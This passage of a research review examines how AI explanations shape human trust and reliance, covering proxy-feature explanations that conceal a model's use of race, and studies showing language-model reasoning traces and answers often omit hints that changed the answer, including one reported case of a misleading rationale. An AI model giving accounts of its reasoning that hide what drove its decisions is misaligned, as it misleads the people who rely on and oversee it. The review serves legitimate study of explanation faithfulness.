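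*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI that combined several kinds of input. The study varied how finely the AI broke down its advice and whether it added explanations in ordinary language. With a richer interface, people followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% instead of 43.8%). In signal detection terms, they became readier to accept advice (c fell from −0.31 to −0.56) but hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong (d' rose only from about 0.31 to 0.38). They still benefited on balance because the AI was right in 75% of trials, so they followed about seven more right recommendations and two more wrong ones per 100 trials.

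### Persuasion without careful reading

Explanations may also mislead people by directing their attention. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that begins with praise and ends with criticism. If the AI wrongly classifies it as positive and highlights only the opening, a reader may stop there and miss the criticism. This can happen even if the reader has no particular opinion of the AI's competence.

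When the AI was less confident, some explanations highlighted evidence for both answers. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate, which would also have required them to find better answers.

Many users barely read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told some participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. About 87% of these participants missed it, though they had little reason to read further because the AI had agreed with their first answer. Across the study, people took about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

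When the AI disagreed with people, the form of its explanation seemed to strongly affect whether they switched to its answer. The study used highlighting, bar charts and written text to present the same kind of information about which features mattered. Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9, while highlighting had no significant effect. If someone switches 36% of the time, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises this to about 79%, which is roughly twice as likely. The paper therefore overstates the result when it describes people as 6.5 times "as likely" to switch after reading text.

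Presentation may not be the only reason people were persuaded. The researchers collected the data on text and bar charts in a second round, using a different AI from the first, so some of the difference could come from the AI's advice or from the people who took part in each round.

People with experience of AI were less easily persuaded by text explanations, which multiplied their odds of switching by only about 1.8. Averaged over all forms of explanation and the group given none, they switched to wrong advice 32.3% of the time, against 40.2% for people without experience. They also switched to right advice less often (47.1% against 51.0%), so much of their resistance to wrong advice came from being more sceptical in general.

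Their experience did not protect them from every kind of explanation either. With bar charts, experienced people switched 59.0% of the time when the AI was wrong and 53.0% when it was right. They did much better with text, as the earlier switching rates show. The researchers did not test these subgroup differences statistically, so the differences are best treated as leads for further study.

### Confidence in a first answer

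People sometimes ignore advice no matter how plausible its explanation is. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested explanations unrelated to how the AI reached its predictions. They asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. Participants saw the lyrics and heard a short clip of each song, made their choices, and then reviewed predictions from a simulated AI that was right half the time.

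Half of the participants also saw explanations written by ChatGPT. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked for an explanation. One explanation mentioned the singer's "emotive delivery", although the AI supposedly had access only to the song's artist, country and lyrics.

People changed their answers in only about 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, whether or not they saw explanations. When the AI was wrong, they switched 7% of the time with explanations and 9% without. Yet people who saw explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for those who did not. Only 31 people answered the trust questions, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

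These participants resisted bad advice without recognizing that the explanations were flawed. Most of those who commented found the explanations at least somewhat plausible, and nobody pointed out that some contained information the AI could not have had. They seem to have preferred their own opinions of the songs, which had been right about two thirds of the time.

People who are less sure of their own answers may have no such protection. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which AI advisers argued for true or false claims. When participants got no feedback on the right answers, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only in interactive conversations with participants who were already confident of the true answer. A loan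 officer who rarely learns whether refused applicants would have repaid is in a similar position to the participants without feedback.

Asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice can make them more likely to accept its wrong answers, even if confidence in a first answer protects them. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people predict which students would drop out. Some saw the AI's advice immediately, and others had to decide first. The AI was wrong about four of the 15 students. Deciding first multiplied the odds of accepting its wrong answers by about 1.6 (p = 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong answers.

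Whether explanations raised or lowered reported trust depended on when people saw the advice. The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Advice shown immediately | User decides first |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Explanations were associated with higher trust when people had decided first and lower trust when they had not. The differences were small, but the interaction between timing and explanations was significant. Someone who has already formed an opinion can compare it with the AI's reasons, and may trust the AI more if they match. Studies of explanations and trust may disagree partly because only some ask people to decide first. The effect on trust is a poor guide to behaviour, since trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI.

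Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had spent time on a first answer were more open to the AI's advice afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, in which people who took longer over their first answer were less likely to change it. The two papers use the same task, and two of their groups have the same sizes and conditions, so they appear to share many participants and should not count as independent evidence about people who answer before seeing the AI's advice.

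### The effect on accuracy across studies

If explanations lead people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, their overall effect on accuracy could easily be small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 33 studies of classification tasks, reported in 27 articles. It measures effects by the standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread between people.

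People who saw an AI's answers with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but that figure includes the benefit of the answers themselves. People who saw explanations did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the AI's answers alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of individual accuracy were 10 percentage points, explanations would add about 0.9 percentage points.

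Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems included unclear random assignment, removal of participants after assignment, and possible selective reporting. Explanations added 0.05 standard deviations in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average effect fell to 0.07, with a confidence interval that just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

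This pattern doesn't prove that poor methods produced the larger effects. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The pattern also didn't appear when Haag compared explained advice with no help. In that comparison, gains were larger in studies with a low risk of bias than in those with some concerns about bias, although the difference was not significant.

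The three types of explanation did not differ significantly in their effect. Feature attributions added 0.11 standard deviations and similar examples 0.07, while counterfactuals made almost no difference (−0.02), though their interval was wide (−0.26 to 0.21). The analysis excluded tasks in which people estimate a number, such as a house price, and studies in which each person tried several kinds of support.

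Because Haag's measure counts only correct decisions, an average close to zero could mean that explanations rarely change users' decisions, or that they often do, but the gains and losses cancel out.

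## Explanations that omit what the model relied on

An explanation can predict every decision a loan model makes and still name a feature the model didn't rely on. This can happen when two features are correlated in the data, because rules based on either one then give the same answers. A loan officer who reads every explanation carefully can therefore still be wrong about why the model rejects applicants.

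### Matching every output with the wrong feature

A hypothetical model refuses every Black loan applicant and approves every white one. A bank runs it on 100 applications from a town where all 40 Black applicants live in the East postcode and all 60 white applicants live in the West. The loan officer sees an explanation that mentions only postcode: the model refuses applicants from the East and approves those from the West.

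| Applicants | Race | Postcode | Model's decision (uses race) | Rule's decision (uses postcode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Black | East | Refuse | Refuse |
| 60 | White | West | Approve | Approve |
| 0 | Black | West | Refuse | Approve |
| 0 | White | East | Approve | Refuse |

The rule matches the model's decision on all 100 applications, so its fidelity is 100%. But the rule is unfaithful, because postcode has no effect on the model. If a Black applicant moved from the East to the West, the rule would predict approval and the model would still refuse. The fidelity score doesn't reflect this because the data contain no such applicant.

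Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, distinguish protected features such as race from proxy features, which can stand in for them. Few real proxies are perfect. Suppose five of the Black applicants lived in the West and three of the white applicants lived in the East. The rule would mispredict the model's decisions for these eight people, and its fidelity would fall to 92%, which still sounds good. The rule would approve the five Black applicants and refuse the three white ones, but the model would do the opposite. An officer would have no reason to suspect race from the 92% alone, but would soon suspect it after looking through the eight disagreements.

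To measure faithfulness, researchers need independent knowledge of what the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained text classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, and LIME identified more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple models, but researchers can't run the same check on a complex model because they don't know which features it uses.

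A different check is to damage a model and see whether its explanations change. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, researchers replaced the learned values in the higher layers of an image classifier with random ones. Several attribution methods, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same heat maps as before. Those heat maps can't reflect much of what the higher layers had learned, and they could make a broken model look sound.

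### When a misleading explanation exists

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, put the problem in mathematical form. Let B be the model and E an explanation that also makes predictions, such as a list of rules. L(E, B) is the average disagreement between them. If every disagreement counts equally, this is the share of cases on which their outputs differ, and

fidelity = 1 − L(E, B)

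They call an explanation *misleading* if it leads a user to the wrong decision about whether to trust the model. This includes an explanation that leads people to distrust a good model. Whether an explanation is misleading depends on the user, but whether it is faithful does not. If an officer rejects the race-based model because judging people by postcode seems unfair, the unfaithful explanation has not misled that officer, because rejecting the model was the right decision.

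To prove results about misleading explanations, Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that users will accept an explanation only if it shows certain features, leaves out certain others, and disagrees with the model only to a limited extent. They call an explanation *potentially misleading* if it would mislead users under these simple assumptions.

Their first theorem is that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading. The proof is a numerical version of the postcode example, with two features that always have the same value in place of race and address. The model outputs 1 when the second feature, which users object to, is at least zero. The explanation applies the same test to the first feature, which users want to see. The model and the explanation always give the same output, so L(E, B) = 0.

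Their second theorem covers imperfect proxies. It applies to models that users would reject if they knew which features the models used, and it gives a condition under which a potentially misleading explanation must exist:

L(E, B) + 2ε<sub>R</sub> + ε<sub>A</sub> ≤ ε<sub>+</sub>

Here E is the best available explanation of the model, with objectionable features allowed. The term ε<sub>R</sub> is how often the model disagrees with the closest substitute that uses only acceptable features, and ε<sub>A</sub> is the fidelity lost when an explanation of that substitute must be acceptable too. On the right, ε<sub>+</sub> is the most disagreement that users will tolerate. The term ε<sub>R</sub> counts twice because the argument goes from the model to its substitute and back, and outputs can differ at each step. If each of the three quantities on the left is 1%, the total is 4%, so users who tolerate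 5% disagreement could receive a potentially misleading explanation.

A stricter fidelity requirement makes this less likely, but it helps little when other features predict race very well, because removing race from the explanation then barely lowers its fidelity.

### Willingness to deploy a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested these ideas on decisions about whether to release defendants on bail, using records of about 32,000 defendants from US state courts. Their participants were law students. Sixteen said they knew the bail process in depth, and 31 had at least some familiarity with it.

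In a first survey, all 47 students said which of 37 features a model should or shouldn't use. They most wanted it to exclude race and gender, and to consider previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but not jail terms or missed court dates. It correctly classified 83% of the defendants in the test data.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of three explanations of it. They then answered a yes-or-no question about whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, which comes close to asking directly about perceived maturity.

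| What participants saw | Race and gender shown | Jail terms and missed court dates shown | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

People were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw the explanation with only the wanted features as when they saw the classifier itself. The three explanations had similar fidelity, so fidelity is unlikely to account for this. Participants' reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. The effect occurred even though all participants had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

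The groups were small. The percentages imply that one of 11 people would deploy the classifier after seeing its rules, one of ten after the explanation with all four features, and seven of ten after the one with none of them. The 88% is consistent with eight of nine, rounded down, and so is the ratio of 9.8. If these counts are right, a difference as large as one in 11 against eight in nine would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. The size of the ratio is much less certain, because it would have been 4.9 if one more person had trusted the classifier after seeing its rules. The groups were also too small for the gap between 70% and 88% to show that adding the wanted features made any difference.

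The experiment is about whether the classifier was fit to deploy. It did not measure whether participants could tell which bail predictions were wrong. The students rejected the classifier because of the features it used, and a biased model can still be accurate. The participants reasoned sensibly about deployment from what they saw. An explanation that listed only previous jail terms, missed court dates and other ordinary features gave them no sign that race and gender had been left out.

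Six other participants could explore several explanations of the same classifier, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one said they would trust the classifier. That is encouraging, but the group was very small, and the participants had to think to ask about race.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (November 2026), a study of parole decisions, tested explanations that address fairness openly. On most measures, people who received AI advice with these explanations made less biased decisions than people working alone. Three measures, two concerning race and one concerning sex, showed no significant improvement. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice. The study also found no significant reduction in automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a system's output. Explanations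 about fairness may therefore help people make fairer decisions without helping them notice when the AI is wrong.

### Explanations with visible faults

The misleading bail explanations looked reasonable. Other experiments have used unfaithful explanations that also looked wrong, and their results are less consistent.

Papenmeier and colleagues asked people to classify 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with predictions from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw the four words that mattered most to the classifier highlighted in each tweet, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlighting. To test how much the predictions depended on the highlighted words, the researchers deleted all the other words and ran the classifiers again. The most important words alone reproduced 97% to 100% of the original predictions, and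 the random words reproduced 72% to 77%.

The table uses the 286 valid responses. Trust is the average score on a 19-item questionnaire. The last column shows how often people switched to the classifier's answer when their own was right and the classifier's was wrong.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighting | Reported trust | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Important words | 2.7 | 36% |
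| 97% | Random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Important words | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random words | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Important words | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random words | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Accuracy affected reported trust more than explanations did. Neither kind of highlighting raised trust at any level of accuracy. Both kinds lowered it for the 97%-accurate classifier, and random highlighting also lowered it for the 76%-accurate one. No explanation made people trust the classifier that was almost always wrong. They could judge the tweets themselves, so its errors were obvious.

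Reported trust did not match behaviour for the 97%-accurate classifier. People who saw no highlighting reported the most trust but were the least likely to follow its wrong predictions. Those who saw the important words reported less trust and followed wrong predictions six times as often. But a classifier this accurate makes at most about one mistake in 15 tweets, and each group had only about 30 people, so each group's rate of following wrong predictions is based on roughly 30 decisions or fewer. Papenmeier and colleagues describe their behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable.

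People may also judge predictability poorly. The 3%-accurate classifier always gave the opposite answer to the 97%-accurate one, so the two were equally predictable. Yet people rated the predictability of the 3%-accurate classifier at about 2.0 on average, compared with about 3.0 for the accurate one. They seem to have assumed that a classifier that is often wrong is also unpredictable.

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* found no clear effect of faulty explanations when 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs of faces. Everyone in the explanation groups saw predictions from the same fairly accurate model. One group also saw that model's own heat maps, which focused on areas such as the eyes and the lines of the face. A second group saw heat maps from another model that the researchers had trained on photographs with brighter backgrounds for older people. A third group saw random heat maps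 that highlighted the area around the face.

The researchers measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's prediction. Compared with people who saw predictions alone, those who also saw either kind of faulty heat map guessed about half a year further from the model's prediction, and those who also saw the genuine heat maps guessed about 0.4 years closer. None of these differences was statistically significant.

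These results don't prove that faulty explanations have no effect. For random heat maps, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 years closer to the model to 1.5 years further away, and the researchers note that effects near the ends of these ranges would be sizeable. But people also rated the explanations surprisingly favourably. Their average ratings for ease of understanding and reasonableness, out of 7, were 5.37 for genuine heat maps, 5.05 for those from the second model and 4.71 for random ones.

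Some participants noticed the faults. One described the explanations as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the model had recognized faces poorly but accepted its predictions because the ages sounded mostly correct. That was reasonable for this model, since the random heat maps had nothing to do with how it estimated age. But the participant could not have known this, and would probably have done the same if the model really had been judging age by the wall.

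Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, found that wrong explanations reduced agreement with an AI. Participants answered 20 yes/no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. The AI answered 16 of the questions correctly. Some participants saw its answers with explanations showing which parts of the video it had used and which actions, objects and places it had detected there. Others saw the same answers with explanations taken from different questions. Each condition had about 40 participants.

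With the wrong explanations, people agreed with the AI less often and made significantly more errors than with its answers alone. They also made more errors than a group that had no AI help. With the genuine explanations, people agreed with the AI more often and made fewer errors than with its answers alone. Faithful explanations therefore improved decisions in this experiment, where people could check the evidence by watching the video.

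Nourani and colleagues conclude that the wrong explanations made people distrust the AI, but the explanations may instead have misdirected their attention. They pointed to particular parts of the video, so someone looking for an orange might have watched the wrong part, seen no orange and answered "no". That would reduce agreement with a correct "yes" without any loss of trust. Two other results fit this reading. People who saw wrong explanations estimated the AI's accuracy no lower than the other groups did, and they predicted that it would answer as many new questions correctly.

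The difference from the age study may also be due to how people could use the explanations. Participants guessing ages could ignore the heat map and look at the face. In the video task, people could use the explanation to find the evidence, so a wrong one could lead them to look in the wrong place.

### Visible faults in the model

An odd-looking explanation can also be faithful, and then it reveals a fault in the model. In the husky-and-wolf experiment, for example, most of the graduate students rejected the classifier after seeing that it relied on snow.

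Ribeiro and colleagues also found that people without training in machine learning could use such clues. They asked workers recruited online which of the two classifiers of texts about Christianity and atheism would do better in the real world. One of the classifiers relied partly on irrelevant words such as "Posting". The workers saw both classifiers' explanations of the same few documents side by side. With the best method of selecting explanations, about 90% chose correctly, according to the summary in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*. Choosing by accuracy on the original test data would have given the wrong answer.

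In a further experiment, workers marked words that the worse classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Ten people took part in the first round, and others built on their results over two more rounds. The three rounds took under 11 minutes of work in total and improved accuracy on web pages from outside the original data. The workers had not seen these pages and only had to recognize that some words had nothing to do with religion.

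The results in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* were more mixed. Participants rated from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. The median ratings for the three attribution methods tested were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier; 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background of the photographs; and 1, 2 and 1 for one trained on wrong labels.

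Most participants said the attributions for the background-dependent classifier did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the classifier. People rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The researchers conclude that participants relied more on predictions than on attributions, but note that this may be because the task was to name dog breeds. People who can't judge the predictions might pay more attention to the explanations.

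The ratings for the background-dependent classifier are less discouraging than this conclusion suggests. With two of the three methods, they were two points lower than for the sound classifier. But every participant saw attributions, so the study can't show how much of that difference the attributions caused.

A person who thinks a classifier is relying on the wrong thing still has to decide whether this matters. Participants probably found it easier to reject the husky-and-wolf classifier because they had studied machine learning and because its errors occurred exactly where the snow was misleading.

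### Implausible explanations and unfaithful ones

Perhaps users notice when an explanation is implausible but can't tell when it is unfaithful, which would reconcile these experiments. The table compares them on this point.

| Explanation | Faithful? | Plausible? | Users' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail rules without race and gender | No | Yes | Most would deploy the model |
| Random words in tweets | No | No | Less reported trust in the 97%- and 76%-accurate classifiers |
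| Random heat maps on photographs of faces | No | No | No significant change in trust |
| Explanations from other video questions | No | No | Less agreement and more errors |
| Snow behind wolves | Yes | No | Most rejected the model |
| Background behind dogs | Yes | No | Mixed recommendations |

People often noticed implausible explanations, but this did not reliably change what they did. In the age study, some participants saw that the heat maps highlighted the wall and followed the model anyway. In the earlier experiment with cats and dogs, however, senseless highlighting lowered people's estimates of the classifier's accuracy.

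When people did react to an implausible explanation, they could not tell whether the model or the explanation was at fault. Snow behind a wolf and random words in a tweet both look like bad reasons for a prediction. People are right to lose trust in the model that uses the snow, but wrong to lose trust in the other model over the random words, because it used different words. Users who lower their trust whenever an explanation looks strange will therefore reject some sound models as well as some flawed ones.

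The second half of the supposition has better support, but from fewer studies. Only the bail experiment tested an explanation that was both unfaithful and plausible, and people mostly accepted it, as the supposition predicts. Papenmeier and colleagues leave this combination for future research.

*When AI Persuades* (February 2026) compared deceptive explanations with benign ones. People who said they based their trust on the explanation had nearly the same level of trust in both cases, and it depended mainly on how plausible the explanation was. Prior knowledge could make people less accepting of deceptive explanations when they felt confident in their expertise.

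Whether people can notice that an explanation is unfaithful depends on what else they can see. Someone who sees only a plausible explanation that matches the model's output has no evidence that it is unfaithful, but someone who can also change an applicant's race and rerun the model can quickly find out. A loan officer with many files could also notice that the explanation keeps failing for one group of applicants, as it did for the eight people in the imperfect postcode example.

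### Cues that nobody thought to look for

The best-known successes involve cues that anyone would recognize once pointed out, such as snow or an email header. A bank or hospital checking a new model usually doesn't know what to look for. Test scores may not help either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that validation and test data often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data. A model that relies on these patterns can therefore score well until it is deployed.

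*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* tested whether explanations help in this situation. Its participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers for deployment on the same scale from 1 to 5. The researchers told half of the conditions about possible misleading cues and left the others uninformed. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none:

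- **Feature attribution** was a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered.
- **Concept activation** showed how much the output depended on named concepts, such as a striped pattern.
- **Training examples** were the images from the training data that had most influenced the prediction.

The table gives median ratings. A useful explanation should produce high ratings for the sound model and low ones for the flawed model.

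| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who did not know about the possible cues did not clearly reject the flawed model, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only people who saw concept activation clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. The researchers conclude that the explanations were ineffective when people did not know about the cue.

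Uninformed participants who saw attributions or concept activation rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one, while those without explanations rated them the same. These explanations may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. Training examples lowered ratings of both models equally, which suggests general caution rather than an ability to tell the models apart.

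The same paper compares heat maps without involving users. The researchers trained models on X-rays in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background was a cue to the answer. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to new images changed its output to the associated answer more than 85% of the time. Heat maps can reveal that a model relies on the tag or stripes when people know to look for them and the images contain them. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blurred background, which has no distinct object for a heat map to highlight.

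Heat maps also highlighted the hospital tag on images when the model did not rely on it. The researchers compared these maps with an ideal map for a model that used only the tag. Across the X-ray and dog-breed tasks, similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. On this scale, two random natural images score below 0.005, and anything above 0.75 counts as high. A hospital that trusted these maps could reject a sound model because the maps wrongly suggested that it relied on the tag.

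*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common way to score how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown cues, and argues more optimistically that some may be effective. But the scores rate the explanation methods, and readers can still overlook a clue that an explanation contains, as some of the people who recommended the background-dependent dog classifier seem to have done.

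A more basic problem is that an ordinary heat map cannot show when a model is responding to something missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an image classifier trained on data in which a coloured patch indicated the correct label. The classifier mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow, and a heat map of the photograph could not show that the missing patch was the cause. The researchers found the cause by tracing the error back to the training images that had influenced it most, where a red patch stood out. A loan officer would have the same difficulty if a model refused an applicant because her file lacked an irrelevant mark that approved files usually had.

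Examining many explanations together may also reveal patterns that a single explanation can't. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method that finds sounds that recur across a classifier's explanations, for people to review. The method reliably found misleading links in datasets where the researchers controlled which ones were present. For example, it revealed that a classifier was using laughter to predict applause.

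The reviewer still has to recognize that a recurring feature is a bad reason. This is easy with laughter, which anyone can tell from applause. But if a loan model's explanations often included how long applicants had kept the same phone number, a reviewer might well take this for a sensible sign of stability.

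## Explanations and reasoning traces written by language models

If a bank replaces its loan model with a language model, a loan officer can ask why it recommends refusal and get an answer in full sentences. The answer can leave out what the model relied on, just as a rule about postcodes can conceal the use of race. It can also be just as fluent when the recommendation is wrong. Researchers have mostly studied whether such explanations are faithful by experimenting on models, and how they affect trust by experimenting on people.

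### How a model produces a rationale, a trace and a summary

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To produce each token, it does a limited amount of computation on all the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated.

Suppose the model outputs "refuse" and the officer then asks why. The model generates a *rationale* to fit the application, its own answer and the officer's question. It has no record of how it reached "refuse", so it can cite the applicant's low income, a familiar reason for refusing a loan, even if her district made the difference. The officer could ask for the answer and the reasons together, but Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation may influence the decision. The officer might then read a justification for an answer that the model would not have given if asked for the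 answer alone.

A *reasoning trace* is more plausibly faithful than an explanation written after the answer, because the model writes the trace first and uses it to reach the answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to show why the trace may still not be an explanation. Someone has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. They would write down the intermediate results they need later, but not every calculation, and they might use abbreviations that nobody else understands. A visitor could easily misread the board, even though the solution depends on it.

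In symbols, the text grows like this:

S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>)

S<sub>k</sub> is the text after k steps, M(S<sub>k</sub>) is the token the model generates from it, and ⊕ means adding that token to the end. Only the text carries information from one step to the next, so it has to contain whatever the next step needs, but it doesn't have to describe how the model worked that out.

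Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the earlier ones:

42 = 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1

The list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" contains every number the program needs to get 42, but not the rule for combining them. Another program could store 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, subtract 10 from each before calculating, and reach the same answer. Its stored numbers would mislead anyone who assumed the program used them unchanged.

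This argument shows that a trace can help produce a right answer without explaining it, but not how often that happens. One way to find out is to damage traces and see whether the answers change. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut traces short and inserted mistakes. The answers depended on the traces much more on some tasks than on others.

Many users never see the trace itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of it. A summary lacks anything the trace left out, and it can also omit things the trace includes. If a long trace mentions an applicant's income twenty times and her district once, a short summary will probably mention only her income.

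### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can leave an important influence out of their explanations. The researchers added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to models that write reasoning traces, using six kinds of hint. The test has four steps:

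1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a sentence stating that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

If a hint changes 20 out of 100 answers, and the traces for five of those 20 acknowledge it, the model scores 25%. The score excludes the other 80 traces, so 25% does not mean that three quarters of all traces are unfaithful.

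Young reports that in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

Both models date from early 2025. Young has since run the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did. On average, the models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints given as someone else's opinion. A loan officer who adds "I'd refuse this one" to a request could therefore change the model's recommendation and find no sign of it in the trace.

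Young also searched the traces and final answers for keywords related to the hint. About 87.5% of traces contained them, but only 28.6% of final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their final answers. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the trace. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

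These scores depend partly on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall scores differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models or studies mean little.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might make a model examine option B more carefully and find good reasons for it, and the trace could report those reasons accurately. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that the hint might instead lead to illogical reasoning that the model would otherwise have recognized as flawed, or add a slight bias that builds up mostly unseen. The hint test can't distinguish between these cases, but in all of them the user doesn't learn that the model would have answered differently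 without the hint.

### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

The hint test checks whether an explanation omits one planted hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much useful information explanations contain in ordinary cases. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and each model explained its answers. Five other AI models then predicted, once without the explanation and once with it, how the first model would answer a question about a similar case that differed in at most two features.

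The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest possible one:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain would be 6/20, or 30%. The explanations of all 18 models helped, with gains ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. In percentage points, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8. The researchers drew the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

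A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. If they are right, readers can learn something from a model's explanation of its answer that they couldn't learn from a plausible explanation written by someone else.

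However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. The rate was 13% to 15% for the smallest models and mostly 6% to 8% for larger ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model made the car swerve into the men.

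In the income task, changing a person's education raised the likelihood of a highly misleading explanation by a factor of about 1.4, while changing their sex, race or age made almost no difference. Most of the misleading explanations therefore don't seem to be attempts to hide social bias.

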